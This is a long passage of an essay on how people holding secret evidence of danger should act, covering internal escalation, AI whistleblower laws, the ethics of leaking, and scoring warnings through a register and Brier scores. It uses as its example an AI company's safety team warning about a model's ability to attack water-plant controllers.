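The team first writes down what it warned of, how likely it thought the danger was, what it asked for, who heard the request and what they answered. It then sends this record to the chief executive for correction. Some people reconsider when they have to confirm in writing that they read a warning and decided not to act. The record also prevents a later argument like the one over who had warned whom about Curveball. Writing it takes an afternoon and perhaps loses the team some goodwill. The record should refer to the transcripts by file number and stay on the company's systems. An engineer who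 takes transcripts home may break the law or her contract, and she gives the company a reason to dismiss her that has nothing to do with the warning.

Next the team asks for a second reviewer, ideally one whom the chief executive helps to choose. This is a small request, so the team can learn something from a flat refusal. The review takes time, and the team has to accept that it may not support their view. If an independent engineer reads everything and does not confirm the danger, the team's estimate should fall from 47% to about 16%. On the official's original figures, a 16% chance still justifies a short delay, but it is a weak basis for risking a career.

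If the reviewer confirms the danger and the chief executive still refuses to act, the team can go to the board of directors, who can overrule the chief executive. Directors may care more about legal liability than a manager with a sales target does, though they also want the company to make money. In a government agency, the team can go to the inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand documents and interview staff. An inspector general can expose a bad decision but usually cannot reverse it. Going over a manager's head often damages the working relationship permanently, even if the manager never openly retaliates.

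The team can then turn to outside authorities. A regulator may be able to demand the transcripts and order the company to act, but only if the law gives it power over that kind of danger. The team should therefore look for an agency that can reduce the harm, even if it has no power over AI. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates reports of flaws in industrial controllers and can warn the plants without the AI company's cooperation. A legislator with access to secrets can question officials in private, though rules on closed briefings may prevent any public statement. At this stage the engineer needs her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

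The last lawful step is to resign and say why, without revealing anything restricted. Robin Cook, a former British foreign secretary, left the cabinet on 17 March 2003 over the coming invasion of Iraq. He had received a private intelligence briefing the month before. He told Parliament, without describing any source or document, that Iraq probably had "no weapons of mass destruction in the commonly understood sense of the term". His resignation did not stop the war, which Parliament approved the next day, but it put an informed and correct doubt on the public record.

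A person who resigns loses their income, their access to the evidence and their influence over colleagues. At an AI company they may also lose their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it. The engineer in the water-plant case could say that she resigned because the company is releasing a model she considers dangerous, give the dates of her warnings, and name the authority that has the details. She should leave out the word "controllers" if it would tell an attacker where to look. Former officials who had security clearances may have to submit such a statement for review before they publish it.

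### Legal protection for staff of AI developers

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation, but they do not oblige anyone to act on a report. The table compares the main rules as of late 2026, including the separate system for American intelligence staff.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | Contracts cannot block reports to these recipients, but the law gives no permission to share classified information |
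| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies, and in some cases the public | Permits sharing company secrets if necessary to reveal a breach, but leaves national rules on classified information in place |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Contracts cannot remove the protection, but it covers only lawful acts |
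| US rules for intelligence staff | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees of Congress | Permits sharing classified information through secure channels |

SB 53 protects what it calls covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this definition to include anyone who works on information security, or to include only part of a safety team. SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom an amendment removed from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. If the water-plant company had hired an outside firm to rebuild the replica, the firm's engineers could not rely on SB 53.

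The law's definition of catastrophic risk may also exclude the water-plant danger. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and the Institute for Law & AI reads this as leaving out attacks that a person directs. The team mainly fears criminals who would tell the model what to attack. The harm must also meet the law's threshold for casualties or damage. An engineer needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but a court could accept her facts and still decide that the definition does not cover the danger she reported.

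She has stronger legal protection if the company has broken the law, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk or by ignoring its own published safety framework. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports such a breach to a government agency. A 2016 federal law also protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret to an official if they do so in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law.

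Under SB 53, the largest developers must let covered employees report dangers internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and report at least every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If the model goes on sale next week, the quarterly report may come too late. Anonymity may also offer little protection, because only a handful of people have seen the transcripts, and the institute notes that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify who made the report.

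If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, so an employee's lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

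The report may achieve little. California law allows the Attorney General to pass it to the governor, legislators, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. But according to the institute, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger when no law has been broken.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people, including relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, but it is narrower in scope. It covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, so a danger that involves no such breach falls outside it. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a well-documented danger could be a breach. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission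 that supervises these models, opened an encrypted reporting channel through which people can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions.

The directive also protects a worker who goes public when the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or when the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal the breach, so publishing the attack commands would not be protected. Someone employed in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but may find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer.

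The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill several gaps in California's law. It would cover former staff and contractors, and set no minimum number of deaths. It would protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a description that closely fits the water-plant case. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and win reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* attributes the need for the bill to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

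Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by the start of January, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. That need not hurt the bill, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

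Congress could also weaken California's rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that a House proposal would replace state safety laws for the most capable models with federal ones. The first draft included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, but employees in California could end up with more protection or less.

### The channel for intelligence staff

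Unlike AI employees, American intelligence staff have a route for passing on the classified evidence itself. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends the complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to Congress's intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, after telling the agency and following its security instructions.

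An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about policy. An analyst who thinks the president has misjudged a risk probably cannot use this route. Protection against retaliation is also weaker than in California because it relies mainly on reviews within the executive branch rather than on the courts.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer used the route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it. Under political pressure, the White House released the complaint in late September. The route worked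 in the end, mainly because legislators knew there was a complaint to ask for. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

### The dispute over unauthorised disclosure

When every lawful step fails, some people consider breaking the rules. The journalist Barton Gellman defended breaking them in a 2003 lecture at Princeton. While reporting on the search for weapons in Iraq, he had watched an American team break into a suspected weapons site and find vacuum cleaners. The military classified the result, although citizens judging the war might reasonably have wanted to know it.

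Gellman argues that secrecy disputes involve two values, national defence and self-government, and that nobody can be trusted to weigh them alone. Reporters are not trained to judge harm to security and answer to no one for the consequences. Citizens have to judge the president, so the president cannot be allowed to decide what they may know in doing so. Courts usually defer to the executive, Congress depends on it for information, and inspectors general cannot declassify anything. Gellman therefore defends a continuing struggle in which officials try to keep secrets, reporters try to find them, and neither side has complete control.

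He does not want to publish everything. He says newspapers like his ask the responsible agency before printing a secret, and withhold the names of undercover agents, future military operations and anything else that puts lives at concrete and immediate risk. He thinks a secret does more damage to self-government when citizens don't know it exists, because they can't allow for it, and when it is kept past an election or a vote in which it matters.

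Sagar agrees that leaks can expose abuses that official oversight misses, but doubts that leakers and reporters, whom nobody elected, have any right to decide what to disclose. He also argues that a democracy cannot simply legalise leaking, because it would then be authorising some officials to reveal what it had authorised others to keep secret. He does not accept the comparison with civil disobedience, because protesters who break a law openly take the punishment themselves, while an anonymous leaker puts other people's safety at risk and hides the motives that the public would need to judge. Anonymous sources can also mislead the public, though Sagar thinks a competitive press may expose some of them. Judith Miller of *The New York Times* relied on such sources for reports on Iraq's weapons that helped to make the case for war. When no weapons turned up, other journalists drew attention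 to her use of those sources.

In a later book, *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar sets conditions for a justified disclosure. It should reveal serious wrongdoing, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety. The person should disclose no more than necessary and be willing to be named. These conditions are demanding, and meeting the last one can mean prison. But if the person is named, the public can ask what they knew and what they stood to gain.

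His point about legalising leaks is weaker for companies. A legislature can let employees reveal a company's secrets without contradicting its own classification rules, and the EU already lets them do so publicly in some cases.

Another objection is that a leaker is as likely to misread secret evidence as an official is. The risk grows with the number of people who know the secret. Suppose 100 people can each reveal something that ought to stay secret, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one does is

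1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives anyone tempted to leak a reason to ask why colleagues with the same evidence have stayed silent. They may be afraid or know why the disclosure would do harm.

The objection is a reason to make several people agree before anything becomes public. A newspaper that consults experts and the agency provides some of that check, unlike a person who posts files online. A leak is also harder to correct than silence, because someone who stays silent can still speak later. But the objection does not show that officials should decide alone, since they are fallible too and may be hiding their own mistakes.

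### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, commissioned a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. It ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, concluded that successive presidents had misled the public about the war. He began copying it in 1969 and first took it to members of Congress. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, asked the Pentagon for the study. The Pentagon refused, and Fulbright did not publish what Ellsberg had given him. Ellsberg then turned to *The New York Times*, which began printing extracts on 13 June 1971. The government won a court order to stop the newspaper, but the Supreme Court lifted it on 30 June by six votes to three.

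Gellman's argument fits this case well. Secrecy had hidden government deception through two presidential elections in which Vietnam was an issue. The history ended in 1968, so it revealed no future operations. Congress had not acted when it had the chance.

Ellsberg also met most of Sagar's conditions. His evidence was the government's own documents. He withheld four volumes on peace negotiations because he feared that publishing them would hinder the talks. He hid at first but surrendered on 28 June, admitted what he had done and faced up to 115 years in prison. The condition about wrongdoing is harder to apply because the papers mainly showed officials misleading the public about policy, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether that was serious enough to justify breaking the law.

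The official predictions of harm seem to have been wrong. Justice Byron White, who voted for the newspapers, examined the most sensitive items and wrote that he was confident their release would do substantial damage. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. Ellsberg judged the danger better than they did, perhaps because he knew the documents so well.

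That does not settle whether Ellsberg had the right to decide. The Supreme Court ruled only that the government had not justified stopping the newspapers from publishing. A judge dismissed the charges against him in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office, so no jury reached a verdict. One good outcome is also weak evidence that the next leak will turn out well, since the next leaker may know less or take less care. The benefit is hard to measure too, because American forces went on fighting in Vietnam until 1973.

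Publishing the water-plant transcripts, unlike publishing the Pentagon Papers, would directly help an attacker. Gellman's own limits and Sagar's would both rule it out. An engineer who has tried every lawful step could still tell a reporter that the company is releasing the model despite a serious warning from its own safety team, and say which authority has the file. She might be breaking her contract, and SB 53 would not protect her. But she could give her name, and the reporter could question the company and the authority before printing anything.

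## Keeping account of past warnings

Whatever the chief executive decides, somebody should find out later whether the water-plant team was right. The operator's 27% depended on the team warning of 90% of real dangers and 5% of unreal ones, and nobody can know such rates without counting earlier cases. When evidence is public, other people can keep testing a claim for years, but a warning based on hidden evidence may get only the checks that someone arranged beforehand. A holder of such evidence who knows that nobody will look back can also exaggerate without risk of being caught.

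### What to write down

The company can keep a dated register of every warning its safety team gives. The team writes each entry on the day of the warning and may add to it later but not change what it first wrote.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning, 3 March | An AI model can take control of a real plant's dosing pumps through this make of controller |
| Probability | 47%, with low confidence because every run used one replica |
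| What would settle it | The manufacturer's tests on a real controller |
| Date of scoring | 3 June |
| Date of release | When the repair is out, and by next 3 March unless an outside reviewer agrees to a delay |
| Action requested | Delay the model for a month |
| Action taken | Blank until somebody acts or refuses |

If an entry is too dangerous to publish, the team can publish its hash and show the text to the scorer. The scorer should come from outside the company and agree to the wording at the start. Otherwise the team might later reinterpret the entry, for example by claiming that "take control" only meant logging in.

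The register also has to include suspected dangers that the team investigated and dismissed. Suppose the team has investigated 120 suspicions over the years, of which 20 proved real and 100 did not, and that it warned about 18 of the real ones (90%) and 5 of the others (5%). Someone who saw only the 23 warnings would learn that 18 were right, but could not work out the team's false-warning rate without knowing that it had also correctly kept quiet 95 times.

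### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each warning, the scorer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was not, and squares it. The average of these squares is the score, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a team gives ten warnings at 30% and three come true, its score is

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

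If it had given the same ten warnings at 90%, the score would be

(3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.57

Some registers use a version of the score that also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of a forecasting tournament, uses that version, so its scores run from 0 to 2.

The study calls the rule "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. When three warnings in ten come true, a team that says *q* every time scores

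0.21 + (*q* − 0.3)²

which is lowest when *q* is 30%. Exaggerating makes the score worse, and so does playing the danger down.

Seven of the ten dangers turned out not to be real, as the team that said 30% had told people to expect. A sceptic who gave each danger a probability of 0% would have been right seven times but scored worse, at 0.30. The warnings could also have been well worth acting on. On the official's earlier figures, a short delay costs 1 unit and prevents 30 if the danger is real, so ten delays would cost 10 units and prevent 90 across the three real dangers.

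A good score can overstate a team's skill. Anyone who gives a 2% probability to very rare events will score close to 0, so comparisons are fair only between teams that answered the same questions. Saying 30% every time also doesn't help the recipient tell the three real dangers from the rest. A team that gave those three 80% and the other seven 10% would score about 0.02.

Having only a small number of warnings to judge by is another difficulty. If only three of ten warnings come true, that is enough to discredit the team that says 90%, because if its figures were right, three or fewer would come true less than once in 100,000 tries. But ten warnings are too few to distinguish a 30% rate from a 20% rate, because a team whose warnings come true only 20% of the time still has about a one in three chance of seeing at least three out of ten come true.

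Intelligence agencies can keep this kind of score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that one intelligence unit had made over about six years. They found the forecasts well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the analysts said they would, and the analysts good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. Mandel gives examples in Policy Options, such as a judgement that two countries were "very unlikely [1/10]" to decide on an offensive war within six months. An outsider can score a forecast like this because it gives a probability and a deadline.

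The larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), also shows how much of a register cannot be scored when analysts leave out the probability. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,622 forecasts but could assign numerical probabilities to only 2,013. Those were again accurate and, if anything, too cautious, but the accuracy of the other 44% is unknown.

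### When nothing happens

A successful warning can look exactly like a false one, but the scorer can work out how much a quiet year reveals.

Suppose a plant facing a real danger has a 60% chance of being attacked within a year if its controllers are connected, and a 5% chance if they are disconnected. If the operator ignores the warning and no attack occurs that year, its estimate of the probability that the danger is real should fall from 27% to 13%. If it disconnects the controllers and no attack occurs, the estimate should fall only to 26%. A quiet year after a precaution is almost no evidence about whether the warning was right, so the scorer should mark the warning "unresolved" instead of "false". The scorer should also publish the number of unresolved warnings, because a holder with a poor record would like all its failures to be counted as unresolved.

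Other evidence can settle some of these cases. The most direct is a test of the danger itself, so the entry above depends on the manufacturer's laboratory rather than on what criminals do. The operator could also connect a decoy controller to the internet and record whether anyone attacks it. Investigators can look at plants that ignored the warning, though these may have been less attractive targets. Occasionally the police find the attackers' plans.

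With enough warnings, researchers can even estimate the harm prevented. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts using location data from 17 million mobile devices. They compared people's movements in the minutes before and after each alert, then linked those movements to casualty records. They estimate that the public's response avoided 35 to 45% of casualties. Linking movements to casualties makes this estimate much less certain than a count of the dead and injured, but marking every alert without casualties as false would be far less accurate.

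Natural hazards are simpler, because people's actions don't affect whether a volcano erupts. Even then, a warning that does not come true may have been correct on the evidence. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* gives the example of the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean, where people evacuated in 1976–77 and the expected eruption never came. Later reviewers judged the evacuation justified.

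### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

People who hold evidence of a danger with a 30% chance of happening sometimes keep quiet because they fear that a false alarm will make others ignore the next warning. Most of the evidence on this "cry-wolf effect" comes from weather forecasting. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which is slightly more than the seven in ten expected from warnings about 30% dangers.

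*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants used an overnight temperature forecast and a decision aid's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. There were 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that 29 of 45 recommendations to salt the roads were unnecessary (64%) at a normal level of false alarms, and 38 of 56 (68%) at a higher level. People who got more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less and made decisions that cost them more, though the effect was moderate. They also received eleven more recommendations, so some may have followed the advice less because they were tired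 of salting. Reducing false alarms below the normal level made no significant difference to compliance.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

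Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to that by interviewing people within a month of a tornado warning and asking what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that if a county's false-alarm share were ten percentage points higher, the odds of people there acting would be about 18% lower. But the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas over half the warnings were false. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of false alarms they had not noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

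A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and did not find the effect. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken action. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties averaged about 87%. Those who guessed higher were slightly *more* likely to have taken action. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief, and 58% said it would make them more likely to follow the next warning, though what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. The counties were also rather alike in their false-alarm rates, with nearly a third of participants living where every warning had been false, which makes an effect harder to detect.

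The evidence from hurricanes is similar. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, and both storms landed in North Carolina instead. For *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) interviewed residents less than two weeks after the second storm. She found that 42% had left for the first storm and 60% for the second, which was stronger, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. Few people mentioned false alarms as a reason to stay. But among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. These residents preferred to study the storm's path on the Weather Channel and judge for themselves.

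People can also tire of accurate warnings. In Ukraine, people responded less to air-raid alerts as the war went on, and Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert.

These studies give holders a reason to avoid needless warnings, but little reason to hide a 30% danger. The plant operator is in a worse position than the people in South Carolina, because it has no other source to consult, as they had the Weather Channel, and may react more strongly to a false alarm. Giving the probability should help. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* tested this with a game in which players weighed the cost of a precaution against a possible loss. More players took the precaution when forecasts gave probabilities than when they gave flat recommendations, and the cry-wolf effect was stronger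 with flat recommendations.

### The missile gap

Some secret claims can now be checked because governments have opened their files. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. In December 1957 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme. The State Department has since published a later estimate, in which the agencies discussed a range of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy favoured about 140, while the Air Force, the Joint Staff and the State Department's intelligence bureau expected a number near the top.

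In September 1961 a new estimate put the figure at no more than 25, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. The agencies had been arguing about which end of the range of earlier forecasts to believe, but even the lowest was more than five times too high. A range is also hard to score unless forecasters say how often they expect the true figure to fall outside it, because one miss is forgivable if the range should hold nine times out of ten.

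The correction came from spies, intercepted communications and photographs, which closed the information gap in late 1961, according to a historical essay by the CIA. Earlier that year Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, examined satellite photographs with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the missile gap. Soviet launchers were large enough to see from space, and the two men found none.

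The CIA now calls the old estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". In *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a draft talking paper, it said the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It put more of the blame on alarm over Soviet rocket launches and on public comparisons between what the Soviet Union might build and what the United States had planned. This may be fair, but the CIA was judging its own estimates.

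### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 4 August 1964 American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, two days after a real one. Congress responded with a resolution that, according to Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, gave President Johnson "carte blanche" to intervene in the region. The government's case relied partly on intercepted messages that the public could not see.

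Robert Hanyok was a historian at the NSA, which had supplied the messages. He concluded that the second attack never happened, and that the agency had presented its intercepts in a way that kept the full story from Johnson's officials. The National Security Archive quotes his finding that analysts had made the intelligence "fit the claim" of an attack.

His article appeared in a classified NSA journal in early 2001. A researcher, Matthew Aid, requested it in April 2004. According to the National Security Archive, he went to *The New York Times* after learning that senior officials were trying to block its release. The newspaper reported that the officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The NSA published the first batch of documents, including the article, on 30 November 2005, 41 years after the event.

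Even then, it remained an open question whether anyone had mishandled or deliberately skewed the intelligence. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, found Hanyok convincing on the main point, that there had been no second attack, but rejected that charge. Hanyok defended his account in *A Response*. Even when records show which intercepts reached the White House, they seldom show why someone left the others out.

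The missile gap claim was disproved only when the United States obtained new photographs, whereas much of the evidence against the Tonkin claim was in the NSA's own files from the beginning. An outside scorer with access to the intercepts could probably have raised serious doubts within months, while the resolution still mattered.

### Claims that later evidence supported

People who doubt secret evidence are sometimes wrong. Many people thought that Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union, was innocent. In 1995 the NSA began to release Soviet telegrams that American codebreakers had read in the 1940s, and these showed that he had run a spy ring. Prosecutors had not used the telegrams at the trial because doing so would have revealed the codebreaking. The telegrams did not support everything the government had said, and the evidence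 against his wife, Ethel, whom it also executed, was much weaker.

Overcoming Bias' *Should we Defer to Secret Evidence?* quotes the law professor Stuart Benjamin, who lists cases in which he says the government was right. They include Rosenberg, Alger Hiss, an American official accused of spying, and the airstrikes that President Clinton ordered during the Lewinsky scandal. Many people dismissed the strikes as a distraction, but Benjamin says they look different after the attacks of September 11. Those attacks showed that the general threat was real, but not that Clinton had bombed the right targets.

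Governments were right in about half of these cases, but that is a poor estimate of how often they are right overall, because a claim's chance of becoming famous depends partly on whether it was true. Suppose a government makes 1,000 secret claims, and 900 of them are right. If a fifth of the wrong ones cause a scandal, and only one in a hundred of the right ones becomes famous, the public will remember 20 errors and 9 successes. People will think that 69% of the claims were wrong, when the real figure is 10%. The bias can also go the other way if officials destroy the records of their mistakes. Estimating an error rate requires drawing claims at random from a complete register.

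### Trustworthy holders and later punishment

The Overcoming Bias essay proposes two ways to make secret claims more reliable. One is to choose unusually trustworthy people beforehand, such as judges with life tenure, bipartisan committees or an independent auditor, and either give them the secrets or let them vouch for those who hold them. The other is to punish deception afterwards, with heavier punishment for lies that are less likely to be discovered.

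Choosing the right people helps immediately, since nobody has to wait for the files to open. Life tenure also removes some reasons to lie. But a trustworthy person may honestly repeat what others have chosen to show them. If Hanyok was right, a White House official in 1964 could have passed on a false account in good faith. A reader of the essay also doubted that members of Congress from the opposing party are especially trustworthy on foreign policy, where they may share the president's interests. The author agreed that these members add little if they don't want to expose anything.

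Punishment is meant to stop lies, and the basic sum is simple. If a company would gain $5 million in publicity from a false warning and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed

$5 million ÷ 0.05 = $100 million

Many people and companies could not pay a $100 million penalty, and the threat of it would frighten honest holders of evidence. If a court wrongly took an honest mistake for a lie in 2% of cases, each honest warning would cost an average of $2 million, and some teams would keep quiet. Punishment also cannot prevent sincere errors, and the missile estimates seem to have been mostly sincere errors.

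Delay weakens the threat further. At 5% interest, a $100 million penalty due in 40 years is worth about $14 million today. A politician may expect to be out of office or dead by then. Johnson died in 1973, 32 years before the NSA released its history. The reader who had doubts about Congress also thought leaders who start wars almost never face punishment unless they are utterly defeated.

The essay accepts that secrets may have to last for decades, but suggests dividing that time into short periods, with a court deciding whether to renew each one. It also suggests withholding part of an official's pay until the facts come out, or having the official promise to pay if they turn out to have misled people. Either could work for an ordinary employee, but the essay admits that a successful lie might bring enough money or a big enough promotion that the penalty would hardly matter.

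A better answer is to score warnings before they are released to the public. An outside scorer with clearance can open the water-plant entry in June, while the people responsible still have their jobs, even if the public can't read it for years. The scorer can then publish summary figures for the team, such as the number of warnings, their average probability and how many came true, without describing any of them.

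The consequences should depend on what the team knew at the time. If it gave a 47% chance of a fault and the manufacturer finds none, the only consequence should be a slightly worse score. If the scorer finds that the team reported 12 successes when its files showed 3, the company should correct the record, tell everyone who received the warning, and require an outside check on any further warnings from the people responsible. These penalties are mild enough for the company to impose, and they come soon enough to affect behavior.
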